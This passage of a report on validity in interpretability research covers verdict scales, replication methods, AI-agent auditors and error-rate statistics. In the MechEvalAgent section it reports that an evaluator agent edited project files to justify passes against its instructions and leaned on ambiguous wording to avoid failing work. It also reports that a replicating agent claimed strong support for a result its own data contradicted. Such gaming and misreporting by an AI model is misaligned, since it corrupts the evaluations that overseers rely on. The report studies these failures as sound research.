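| Steering with SAE features | Change in behaviour when a feature is strengthened | The features are the model's own basic units | A feature can affect behaviour even if another dictionary would divide the activations differently |
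| Causal abstraction | Agreement between the algorithm and the network after interventions | The search found a genuine match | The search may have learned a spurious match that scores well |
| Probing with ablation | Change in behaviour after ablation | The concept is stored in a few places, and ablation removes all of it | If nothing changes, the concept may be spread across the network |

Lin and Liu illustrate the requirements with *Interpretability in the Wild*. The abstract would state a causal claim based on activation patching, and the text would list the method's three assumptions in terms of the IOI circuit.

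The example is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues "never engaged with" Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways, but the paper raising that concern appeared a year after Wang and colleagues' own. Wang and colleagues also tested completeness, and their worst-case results had already cast doubt on the assumption that the circuit contains every pathway. The fifth requirement would have helped most here, because it would have required them to state which conclusions hold even if the circuit is incomplete.

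Lin and Liu also describe the study as patching 10 attention heads, although the published circuit has 26. The slip doesn't affect their argument, but it shows that an audit's claims also need to be traced back to their artifacts.

They answer the objection that their standard is premature by pointing out that it doesn't require any particular theory of causation. Authors would only write down the assumptions their experiments already rely on. This is a good answer, since a patching result depends on the absence of dormant pathways whether or not the paper mentions them.

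Their answer to the worry that disclosure will become a ritual is less convincing. They want reviewers to tell substantive disclosures from boilerplate, but their own two coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. A more practical test is whether the disclosure names a result that would make the authors change the claim. "We assume that patching activates no dormant pathway" fails this test because it names no such result and could appear in any paper. A disclosure that would pass is "If patching the whole MLP block has no effect, we will not claim that the block stores the name's position."

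### A scale for verdicts

The four marks apply to a sentence, while the scale in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* applies to the finding behind it. The scale's levels depend on the kind of evidence available, and each level's minimum requirements include those of the levels below it. The cases come from *Case Studies*.

| Verdict | Minimum evidence | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A testable claim and at least one measurement | SAE features as the model's units of computation |
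| Causally suggestive | Ablating the component changes the behaviour more than ablating a random one of the same size | The IOI circuit |
| Mechanistically supported | The component is enough by itself, affects this behaviour more than others, and does so under varied conditions | None |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result extends to new kinds of prompts or another model size | Induction heads |
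| Validated (within scope) | The function of every component is known, and researchers have confirmed a new numerical prediction and tested the limits of the claim | Modular addition in a small transformer |

Two further verdicts fall outside the scale. "Underdetermined" is for evidence that fits several explanations equally well, and "disconfirmed" is for claims that the evidence contradicts.

An SAE feature that is active mostly on nouns stays at "proposed" until someone ablates it and sees an effect specific to nouns. The IOI circuit has causal evidence and does most of the task by itself, but it stays at "causally suggestive", partly because Wang and colleagues did not test whether the same heads are equally important to unrelated tasks.

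Induction heads rank higher because the evidence for them comes from attention patterns, weights, training histories, ablation and comparisons between models. These methods have different weaknesses, so no single flaw could explain all the results. Running activation patching twice with different settings would not count as independent evidence, since both runs would rely on the same assumptions.

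Nanda and other researchers explained the weights of a network trained on modular addition almost entirely with the clock algorithm. The stated scope of the claim, a one-layer toy model on a single arithmetic task, is still too broad because it would also cover Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, which uses a different algorithm. The claim is safer if it names the particular trained network.

The weakest area of evidence determines the verdict's level, so a high faithfulness score can't make up for an unreliable measurement. A verdict also has to list what nobody has tested. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* explains that this keeps people from upgrading a claim by citing only its strengths. A short verdict on the IOI circuit might read: "Causally suggestive. The 26 heads preserve 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference under mean ablation on prompts from 15 templates. Effects on other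 tasks are untested." Researchers can use the last sentence to choose their next experiment.

A full assessment takes a lot of work. Mechanistic Validity's *Reading This Site* calls for about an hour of reading before anyone uses the verdicts, and the page on the IOI circuit covers 27 criteria. That may be worthwhile for a circuit that dozens of papers build on, but the five-step procedure is a more realistic minimum for most claims.

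The home page of Mechanistic Validity names no author or institution, so readers have to judge the verdicts by their reasoning alone. The site's pages are also sometimes inconsistent. *Verdicts* gives copy suppression as a typical example of "mechanistically supported", while *Case Studies* places it one level lower. *The Five Validity Types* puts "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported" and states that no published paper has reached "validated", but *Case Studies* lists two findings at that level. Anyone who cites one of these verdicts should therefore name the page and list the evidence.

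The audit of the IOI circuit also misattributes a number. *Case Study: IOI Circuit* correctly explains that the 26 heads preserve 87% of the logit difference when everything else is ablated. Later, the same page says that the logit difference falls by 87% when the circuit itself is ablated, but Wang and colleagues' 87% does not come from that experiment.

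## Re-running and replicating the work

Claim-to-artifact tracing can't catch a bug in the code that produced the files, because a claim can match its file even when the numbers in the file are wrong. To find this kind of error, someone has to redo at least part of the work.

### Four checks

Researchers can check a finding in four ways, and each catches different errors.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
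|---|---|---|
| Run the original code again | Missing files, broken code, numbers that differ from the paper | A bug that produces the same wrong number every time |
| Write new code from the paper's description | Bugs, and choices that the paper doesn't mention | A flaw in the design, such as unsuitable prompts |
| Use new data or another model | Claims that are too broad | A wrong explanation that makes the right predictions |
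| Test a rival explanation on the same artifact | Misattribution | Explanations that nobody has thought of |

Suppose a paper reports that head 9.9 attends most to the correct name on 84% of prompts, but the code reads the attention weights one token too early. Re-running the code will give 84% again, while someone who writes it from scratch probably won't make the same mistake and will get a different number. If the original code was right, new prompts could still show that the figure drops in longer sentences. Even if the figure holds everywhere, someone would have to test another explanation before writing that the head selects the name, because an earlier head may select it.

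Miller and colleagues re-measured the IOI circuit and showed how much its score depends on the ablation method. Re-running the original experiment would not have shown this. Both sides of the debate over group multiplication largely agreed on the data, so resolving the dispute required a test of their rival explanations.

### An agent that runs the code

Reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested whether an AI agent could do it for them. Their system, MechEvalAgent, uses Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It receives a project's plan, code, data and report, and works through a checklist of 23 pass-or-fail items in three areas:

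- **Coherence.** The conclusions match the recorded results, and the researchers did what they had planned.
- **Reproducibility.** The code runs, and a fresh attempt gives the same results to within 5%. The agent that makes this attempt sees the plan and the code but not the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent compares the old and new results.
- **Generalisability.** The finding holds for at least one example from a new model and one from new data. The agent has three tries to find a suitable model or dataset.

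The fresh attempt starts from the original code, so it is closer to a re-run than a replication. The generalisability items are also lenient, since one successful example is enough to pass.

Bai and colleagues tried the system on 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate known results, such as the IOI circuit and modular addition. In another ten, an agent had investigated open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories that human researchers had released with their papers, including the one for Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper on editing facts.

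Human judges went through the same checklist and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. The judges averaged 2.2 hours per project, and 3.35 hours per human-written repository. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human-written one.

The paper's breakdown by area doesn't add up to the same totals. It implies that humans and MechEvalAgent found 69 of the same failures, humans alone found 17, and MechEvalAgent alone found 68. The two counts may combine repeated runs of the system differently, but either way, the figure of "51 additional issues" depends on how the issues are counted.

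### What the agent found

In one project, an AI agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit and reported that its result "strongly supports" its hypothesis. The agent's circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, compared with 87% for the published circuit. The negative sign means that the agent's circuit, on its own, slightly preferred the wrong name on average. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent drew its conclusion from memorised papers rather than from its own experiment. The human judge also marked this as a failure but wrote only that the justification was insufficient.

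Another project claimed to have found a circuit for handling unanswerable questions, but ablating that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

Both numbers were already in the projects' results, so a reader who traced the claims to the files could have found the contradictions without running any code.

A project on acronyms did need a new run. Its report gave a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's logits and the full model's, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples. The report didn't mention this, and the human judge missed it.

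The difference does not necessarily count against the finding. If the correlation was calculated across the 20 examples, its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.31 to 0.85, which includes 0.72. A fixed tolerance of 5% will flag many results from small samples because of ordinary random variation. The description was at fault, and adding "on the first 20 examples" would have fixed it.

Human-written repositories had problems too. One, for a paper on erasing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two reported experiments. Another, for a paper on how models track characters' beliefs, included a notebook that wouldn't open because it was missing a closing brace. These problems prevent readers from checking the claims, but they don't show that the claims are false.

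Human judges and the agent also made different mistakes. One judge criticised a project for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason, but MechEvalAgent found in the code that the project switched only after another model failed to load. In a project on multilingual instructions, only the judge noticed that a neuron's reported effect of +0.13 came from a single translation task, not from the average over all tasks.

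### What the agreement figures mean

Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of the system, one that could read only the final report and one that could read all the files but not run anything. The table gives the share of items on which each version agreed with the human judges.

| Version | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
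| Report only | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |
| All files, no execution | Not tested | 57.2% | 20.0% |

The paper summarises this as a drop from above 80% to about 45% on average when the system loses access to the code or can't run it. Reading the report was almost enough to judge coherence, and the drop came from the other two areas.

The restricted versions tended to fail projects on anything they could not verify. The version that couldn't run code failed 87–90% of projects on each generalisability item, compared with 3–10% for the full system. The comparison is therefore better evidence that running code prevents false alarms than that it uncovers hidden errors.

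High agreement is also easy to reach when most items pass. The judges recorded about 42 failures on roughly 300 reproducibility items. An evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them about 86% of the time, more often than MechEvalAgent did, without catching a single failure. The share of failures caught is more informative, and MechEvalAgent caught about 33 of the 42.

The finding that 93% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item is also easy to misread. Most of these failures were errors in individual blocks of code or unnecessary repetition, and humans often disagreed with the agent about what counted as repetition. The new results differed from the originals by more than 5% in 11 of the 30 projects, but led to a different conclusion in only one. AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects. Claiming from these results that over 90% of interpretability research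 is irreproducible would be a serious overreach.

The study's main weakness is the human judgments it uses as its standard. All three judges co-wrote the paper. Only one of them assessed each project, so the study can't show how often two humans would agree. The judges also rated MechEvalAgent's explanations, giving them an average of at least 4.7 out of 5 in each area. These ratings suggest that many of the additional issues are real, but no independent judge confirmed them.

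The system evaluated each project three times and failed an item if any run failed it. This rule catches more errors, but a single mistaken run can cause a false alarm. When Bai and colleagues used a majority vote instead, agreement rose to 89.4%.

The evaluator needs supervision too. In early tests, it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and used version control to watch for changes. They also found that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback and to use ambiguous wording in the checklist as grounds for passing a project.

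### When the agent already knows the answer

An agent that gets the same result as a published paper may have found it by experiment or recalled it from training. Haklay and colleagues ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.1, which could recite most of the IOI circuit without running any experiments.

It was easy to miss that the model had memorised the circuit. While it analysed the heads, its output never mentioned recognising the task. Most of its descriptions didn't use the paper's terms, though one description of head 9.9 included the phrase "name mover". Its results were also imperfect, which a reader might take as a sign of independent work. GPT-5, which graded the descriptions, had also memorised the circuit.

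An agent can also guess the result. Claude did not claim to know the published results on entity tracking, but it could propose a similar algorithm without running any experiments. Researchers have studied only a few circuits in detail, and the components of those circuits tend to have similar roles, so a good guess is often close to the published result.

To test how much the model relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed noise into the results before the model saw them:

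$$(1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{original result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

For the logit lens, for example, shuffling meant reassigning the probabilities to random words. The model was given the true results at $\alpha = 0$ and only noise at $\alpha = 1$. A model that repeated the paper from memory would do equally well at every value of $\alpha$.

Accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ was above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the model's performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. This could mean that the model used memory to make up for the lost information, but it may also have been able to identify the correct name despite the noise. Suppose the logit lens gives the correct name a probability of 60%, and shuffling gives that 60% to "table". At $\alpha = 0.7$, "table" has about 42% and the correct name about 18%. On the next prompt, shuffling gives the higher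 probability to a different word, while the correct name still has about 18%. Over ten prompts, the correct name would stand out because it recurs.

The test therefore shows that the model used its experimental results, but not that it ignored what it remembered. It could have taken a hypothesis from memory and checked it against the data. Human replicators also know the published answer, so knowing it doesn't by itself disqualify an agent. But agreement with the paper is weak evidence unless every number in the agent's report comes from a logged run.

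A stricter test would use a model with GPT-2 small's architecture trained from a different random seed. The published head numbers would not apply to that model, so the agent could still remember the general algorithm but would have to find out which heads carry it out.

### Reproducing a claim without the paper

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that found the IOI circuit, tried to make agents work more independently. Their system, *Mechanist*, uses AI agents to propose hypotheses about neural networks, run experiments and check the results. Its library of 32 interpretability methods includes code and notes on how each method can fail.

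The team chose 16 recent papers on nine topics and gave the system only the claim to be tested. It could not open the paper or its code, so it had to design the experiment itself. Three human experts and two language models then scored the work. The humans gave Mechanist these scores:

| Area | Human score | Examples of what the judges checked |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% | Separate training and test data, and enough of both |
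| Experimental design | 83.3% | Real interventions for causal claims, with suitable controls |
| Execution | 92.2% | No unannounced switch to smaller datasets or fewer models |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% | Results that trace to actual files, and sound statistics |

Claude Code without Mechanist's additions scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower than Mechanist, and an older system called AI Scientist scored 31 to 38 points lower. One difference was that when an experiment called for a particular way of finding a steering direction, Mechanist used it, while Claude Code substituted another. Substituting a method can make a replication misleading, because a failure may come from the new method rather than from a flaw in the original claim. Mechanist did worse on safety research, where it scored 67.4%.

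These scores measure how well the system ran its experiments. Reporting them as "87% of the claims replicated" would be wrong, because a well-run experiment that contradicted the paper could earn a high score if the system explained the difference plausibly.

Even when the paper is withheld, a model may know its results from training, although choosing recent papers makes this less likely. The system can also infer the expected result from the claim it is given. A useful control would be to include some false claims, such as "ablating these heads has no effect" when the effect is large. If the system confirmed those as well, it would be following the prompt rather than the evidence.

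### Second Look Research

Second Look Research is a group set up to replicate AI safety papers, including work on interpretability. It grew out of a forum post in *zroe1's Shortform*, in which zroe1 described struggling to reproduce several well-received papers. One, zroe1 wrote, was "mostly false" and had good statistics only because of a very specific evaluation setup. The post didn't name the papers, so readers can't check this. One commenter suggested asking the authors about missing details first, and warned against confusing fragile results with misleading ones.

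*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* sets out the group's approach. Replicators first implement the paper from scratch, exactly as described. Then they look for anything odd, such as a badly implemented baseline, an effect that appears in only one model family, or a limitation that is obvious in the code but missing from the text.

The document treats a replication as open to as much doubt as the original. If an effect doesn't appear, the replicators may have made a mistake, so they contact the original authors. If the cause remains unknown, they report what they did, what else they tried, and that the implications are unclear. If the original authors still disagree, their comment appears with the replication.

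The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory hosted a pilot fellowship in summer 2026, announced in *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab*. One of the fellowship's published results, *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, replicates part of Lindsey's 2025 study of Claude models.

Lindsey asked the models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. The replicators did the same with 14 open-weight models, from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. They computed a vector for each word by taking the activations from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word and subtracting the average for the other words. They then measured how closely the model's activations aligned with the vector while it copied the sentence.

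In every model, the similarity was higher after "think about" than after "don't think about". Lindsey had compared the results for each layer with zero. The replicators used a stricter baseline, the range of similarities for unrelated words, and the effect still held.

The replicators prefer a simpler explanation of the original result than metacognition, the ability of a model to monitor and control its own thoughts. They think it more likely that the instruction marks some tokens as important and attention heads then attend to them more, as Lindsey had also suggested. They prefer this explanation because, in the new models, the effect appears even below a billion parameters and shows no clear trend with size.

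This is suggestive, but large and small models could produce the same effect in different ways. The replicators acknowledge that confirming the simpler account would require studying the attention circuits. Their title is also broader than their evidence, which comes from three model families. A safer title would be "Internal state control appears in 14 open-weight models".

A related finding from the same study by Lindsey, on introspection, was harder to replicate. The study tested introspection by inserting a concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result on a large open model. Its author concludes that introspection is not a general property of large post-trained models, and suspects that Anthropic's post-training makes the difference.

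One model is enough to refute a claim about all such models if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the effect. It is unclear whether this one was, because the same post cites other researchers who used a softer measure, shifts in logits, and found signs of introspection in two smaller open models. Either way, the result is not evidence against what Lindsey found in Claude.

### Why few people replicate

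Replication takes time and brings little credit. zroe1 estimated that a junior researcher needs 10 to 25 hours to find out how solid a paper is, and that a small team could check most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year. Larger studies cost more to replicate, and even a minimal version can require thousands of dollars for computing alone. The most likely result is that the paper was mostly right, which is useful to know but hard to publish.

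The Echo Prize pays for replications of AI safety results, starting with students because they cost less. One reader replied to zroe1's post by offering $250 for a good-faith attempt, plus a further $250 if the paper failed to replicate. The second payment is a bad incentive because it rewards replicators who stop looking for their own mistakes once an effect disappears.

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* compares searching for bad papers to searching for haunted houses, where investigators find convincing stories whether or not there are ghosts. Second Look therefore chooses papers by five criteria: influence on public debate, how much other research depends on the paper, likelihood of failure, cost, and recency. Because it selects partly for likely failures, its failure rate won't be an estimate of the rate across the whole field.

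Critics have questioned whether such a group is needed, because AI companies probably test the methods they want to use and important results tend to attract scrutiny anyway. The reply in the comments is that companies don't publish these tests, and that other researchers have already built on a result by the time it is famous. This reply is reasonable, but one critic asked for a recent case in which an early replication would have saved much effort and did not get a clear one.

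### Correcting the original text

A failed replication can mean several things, so the correction should match what the replication found. Writing only "this paper did not replicate" is rarely enough.

| Finding | Change to the original text |
|---|---|
| A re-run gives a different number | Correct the number, or state the conditions under which it holds |
| New code doesn't show the effect, and nobody knows why | Keep the result, and add that an independent attempt failed |
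| The effect is absent in another model | Limit the claim to the models that show it |
| A rival explanation fits at least as well | Keep the measurement and weaken the explanation |
| A bug produced the effect | Withdraw the claim |

The corrected sentence for the acronym project is "The logit correlation was 0.66 on the first 20 examples and 0.72 on the full dataset." The introspection claim about "large language models" would become a claim about "the tested Claude models", with a note about the null result on Llama. The report on the IOI project with the −4.2% result should say that the circuit failed to reproduce the behaviour, since changing the claim's scope would not correct it.

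Corrections belong first in the title and abstract. A dated note with the old wording lets readers see which version other papers relied on. Anyone who has repeated the claim in a survey or a feature label needs to correct it there too.

Authors sometimes correct themselves. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a retrospective acknowledging that parts of its original write-up on adversarial training had been misleading. But authors have little incentive to publicise their own errors, and someone with 50 papers can't answer every criticism of each. Under the continuous review that Lan and colleagues propose, readers could see the evidence for a correction even if the authors hadn't agreed to it.

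## How common the errors are

No study seems to have measured how often written claims about interpretability artifacts are wrong. Researchers have published many counts, but a count gives an error rate only if it has a defined unit, a random sample and a standard for "wrong". The unit matters because one paper can contain dozens of claims. The sample has to be random because people looking for errors start where they expect to find them. The standard has to be clear enough for two people to apply it the same way.

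The nearest thing to a rate covers the labels of a single SAE.

### Random labels from one SAE

While preparing training data for SAEVerbalizer, Meng and colleagues drew 200 features at random from an SAE for layer 31 of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They compared each feature's Neuronpedia label with the texts that activated the feature most. For 155 features, those texts had no coherent pattern. They judged 23 of the other 45 labels accurate and 22 inaccurate.

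The error rate in this random sample of 200 labels depends heavily on what counts as an error. Counting only the 22 labels judged inaccurate gives 11%. Also counting every definite label for an incoherent feature as wrong raises the total to 177, or 88.5%. Among the 45 coherent features, the rate is 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 63%. The inspection also relied on the strongest activations, which can make a label seem more accurate than it is.

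Meng and colleagues noticed that good labels were more common among features with low index numbers, so someone who inspected only the first 200 features would probably have formed a better impression of the SAE.

### The audit by Lin and Liu

Lin and Liu counted how often papers leave out the assumptions behind a causal claim. They began with ten well-known papers. One coder searched the main text of each and found no section on identification assumptions, though six papers discussed some assumptions in passing. None of the ten tested an assumption in a way that could have counted against its claim.

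The coder also looked for validation metric substitution, Lin and Liu's term for treating a metric such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions the claim needs. Five of the ten papers did this fully and three partly. The other two were critiques of existing methods.

In a larger audit, two coders independently reviewed 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. They found that 19 papers substituted a validation metric under a strict rule, which resolved disagreements in the paper's favour, and 26 did under a permissive rule.

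The larger audit is seriously limited because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, which would not show a section in the main text. Lin and Liu call the zero out of 30 their robust finding. It is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is the zero out of ten, and the larger sample adds little. Even if those ten papers were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all papers having such a section.

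### How well the coders agreed

Two coders can agree often by luck if most papers get the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each coder gave each answer as often as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

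| Question about the paper | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does it state identification assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could count against the claim? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it substitute a validation metric? | 77% | 0.43 |

The totals for the last question make it possible to see roughly where the 0.43 comes from. Suppose that both coders answered "yes" for the 19 papers in the strict count, and that only one of them did for the seven that the permissive rule adds. If it was the same coder all seven times, the answers look like this:

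| | Other coder: yes | Other coder: no or partly |
|---|---|---|
| **One coder: yes** | 19 | 7 |
| **One coder: no or partly** | 0 | 4 |

They agree on 23 of 30 papers, or 77%. But one coder says "yes" to 26 papers and the other to 19, so chance alone would produce agreement on

$$\frac{26}{30}\cdot\frac{19}{30} + \frac{4}{30}\cdot\frac{11}{30} \approx 60\%$$

of them. Kappa is then $(0.77 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60)$, or about 0.42. The coders covered a little over two fifths of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

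Further checks by Lin and Liu gave mixed results. One recoding of 20 of the papers, again from abstracts, found substitution in 16. When another coder coded the 30 records, kappa against the strict results was 0.25 for substitution and only 0.08 for whether a paper states its assumptions. That coder used "partly" much more often. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement strengthens their case, since clear disclosures would be easy to code. They may be right, but a vague rubric or coding from abstracts would produce the same disagreement.

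### What 19 out of 30 can bear

If the 30 papers were a random sample, we could put a margin of error on the 19. The Wilson interval, which works better than the textbook formula for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 19/30$, $n = 30$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 46% to 78%. For the permissive count of 26, it runs from about 70% to 95%. So even if the 30 papers were a random sample, the share of papers that substitute a metric could be from under half to nearly all, depending partly on the coding rule.

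Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves, so the sampling wasn't ideal. They say that the audit doesn't estimate prevalence and that their argument doesn't need it to. It is therefore accurate to write that their coders, judging from the abstracts, found validation substituted for identification in 19 to 26 of the 30 chosen papers, but an overstatement to write that "63% of interpretability papers" make this substitution.

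The differences between methods are even harder to interpret. Under the strict rule, all six SAE papers and all three causal abstraction papers substituted a metric, compared with two of the seven activation patching papers and eight of the other 14. Lin and Liu suggest that published work on patching illusions has made researchers in that area more careful. But the intervals for SAE and patching papers overlap, since the first starts at 61% and the second reaches 64%. The choice of papers could also explain the gap, if several of the seven patching papers were critiques of the method.

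### Missing evidence and false claims

A paper can be right without stating its assumptions, or state them all and be wrong because one is false. Lin and Liu coded *Interpretability in the Wild* as substituting a validation metric, but the IOI circuit itself has held up fairly well. In each of the 19 papers, a reader of the abstract can't tell what the causal claim depends on, which is a problem for the reader whether or not the claim is true.

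Several larger surveys also count missing evidence. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer 20 yes/no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 19% of the papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability. About 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model, and 11% claimed to include a user study.

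The researchers recorded what papers claim to have done and expressly did not judge whether the work was sound, so the other 44% do not necessarily contain unfaithful explanations. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88%, but with so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 70% to 96%.

They also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Eight had not evaluated whether the explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability, though.

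The reported share of papers with user studies depends heavily on which papers a survey includes. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched Scopus, a database that covers many academic fields, and found the figure in its title. Both surveys measured how often researchers tested explanations on people, and their results differ by a factor of more than ten.

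Joshi and colleagues came closer to counting overreach itself, since they compared the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them. But they did not choose the 50 papers by formal sampling, and the language models doing the grading often disagreed about the wording.

### Error counts for AI research in general

The largest study with a random sample covers AI papers in general. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 papers for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a number in the text that contradicts a table. The program flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue.

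Human reviewers confirmed 263 of 316 flagged mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. The program also found 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted in other papers. Multiplying by the precision and dividing by the share found gives a rough estimate of the true number:

$$4.66 \times \frac{0.832}{0.60} \approx 6.5 \text{ mistakes per paper.}$$

This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. It also assumes that the precision is the same everywhere, although the reviewers checked only papers with a potentially substantive flag.

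The study has a defined unit of counting, a random sample and a standard for what counts as an error, but that standard leaves out most of the errors this report covers. The program's instructions excluded questions of experimental design and other judgement calls. It could catch an abstract that reports 91% where the table has 64%, but its instructions would not lead it to flag a sentence that calls one contributing head "the mechanism".

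A failed reproduction may be the reproducer's fault. Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. According to *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026), a paper counted as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up, so some of the 162 may include claims that failed.

AI agents do worse than that even with more help. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 NeurIPS papers, each with one result to reproduce. For papers with released code, data and trained weights, the best agent succeeded on 41%. For papers without code, the best rate was 15%. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up early. These rates measure the agents' performance, so a headline like "59% of papers fail to reproduce" would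 wrongly attribute the agents' failures to the papers.

In a much bigger effort, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* set coding agents the goal of testing the major claims of every paper at the conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants examined 2,226 papers. At least one claim was verified in 51% of them, and at least one was falsified or contested in 23%. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification, which makes the 23% figure more credible than the agents' reports alone. The figure still covers every topic at the conference, and a contested claim is not necessarily wrong.

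### How often two analysts would disagree

Another approach is to measure disagreement, which needs no standard for "wrong". In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a statement.

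Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. When Mahale dropped circuit size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1%. The rate for random circuits under the same conditions was 38.2%, so the searches found something, but less than someone might think after reading a single confident paper.

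At least one of two contradictory statements must be wrong, but the study can't show which. The 73.2% also depends on the mix of settings. One of the four metrics accounts for 52% of the combinations that produced a statement, because a rule about circuit size discarded most of the others. Researchers don't choose their settings in those proportions. The study also covers only one task in one model.

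### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Put side by side, the figures look as if they might combine into an overall error rate.

| Source | Unit | How it was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A text that a neuron's label covers | 300 of GPT-4's best-scoring labels | Neuron inactive on 36% of texts |
| Meng and colleagues | An SAE feature's label | At random, from one SAE | 22 of 45 inaccurate, among coherent features |
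| Haklay and colleagues | A passage of text, for head 2.6 | The head's name was in doubt | Name didn't fit on 58% of passages |
| Bai and colleagues | A research project | 30 chosen projects, 20 of them by AI agents | 93% failed at least one reproducibility item |
| Lin and Liu | A paper, mostly judged by its abstract | 30 chosen papers | 19 to 26 substituted a validation metric |
| Mahale | A pair of analysis settings | A planned grid for one task | 73.2% led to different statements |
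| Bianchi and colleagues | An AI paper on any topic | At random within each year | 24–36% had a potentially substantive mistake flagged |
| Abid | An ICML 2026 paper on any topic | Papers that participants examined | 23% had a falsified or contested claim |

Averaging these percentages would be meaningless because they count different things. If a label fails on 36% of the texts it covers, whether we count the label as wrong depends on how many failures we accept. The 93% for research projects mostly reflects coding errors, not wrong conclusions.

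Even two rates for the same papers can be far apart if one counts papers and the other counts claims. The ICML participants extracted 35,908 claims, or about 16 per paper. If each claim independently has a probability $p$ of being wrong, the share of papers with at least one wrong claim is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{16}.$$

A paper-level rate of 23% would then correspond to 1.6% of claims. If 10% of claims were wrong, 81% of papers would contain at least one wrong claim. Real errors cluster in some papers, and participants may not have tested every claim, so the 1.6% is only an illustration. But someone who reads "23%" as the chance that a given claim is wrong could be off by a factor of ten or more.

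### Bias in both directions

Critics tend to re-examine claims that already look doubtful, as Haklay and colleagues did with head 2.6. A collection of such cases, including the examples in earlier sections, will make the field look worse than it is.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because an error that nobody looks for stays in the literature as an accepted result. In the dispute over group multiplication, which Lan and colleagues cite, the first account would probably still be uncontested if the second team had studied a different problem. Few papers get this kind of attention. NeurIPS 2019 accepted 1,427 papers, but only 173 entered its reproducibility challenge.

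Both biases can affect the same set of claims. Suppose 100 of 1,000 published claims are wrong, and critics retest the 20 that look most doubtful and find 12 errors. The failure rate among retested claims is 60%, while the share of published claims known to be wrong is 1.2%. The true error rate is 10%, but readers can't estimate it from either figure unless they know how the critics chose which claims to retest.

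Some selection makes results look better, too. GPT-4's typical neuron label was probably worse than the high-scoring ones that Huang and colleagues tested.

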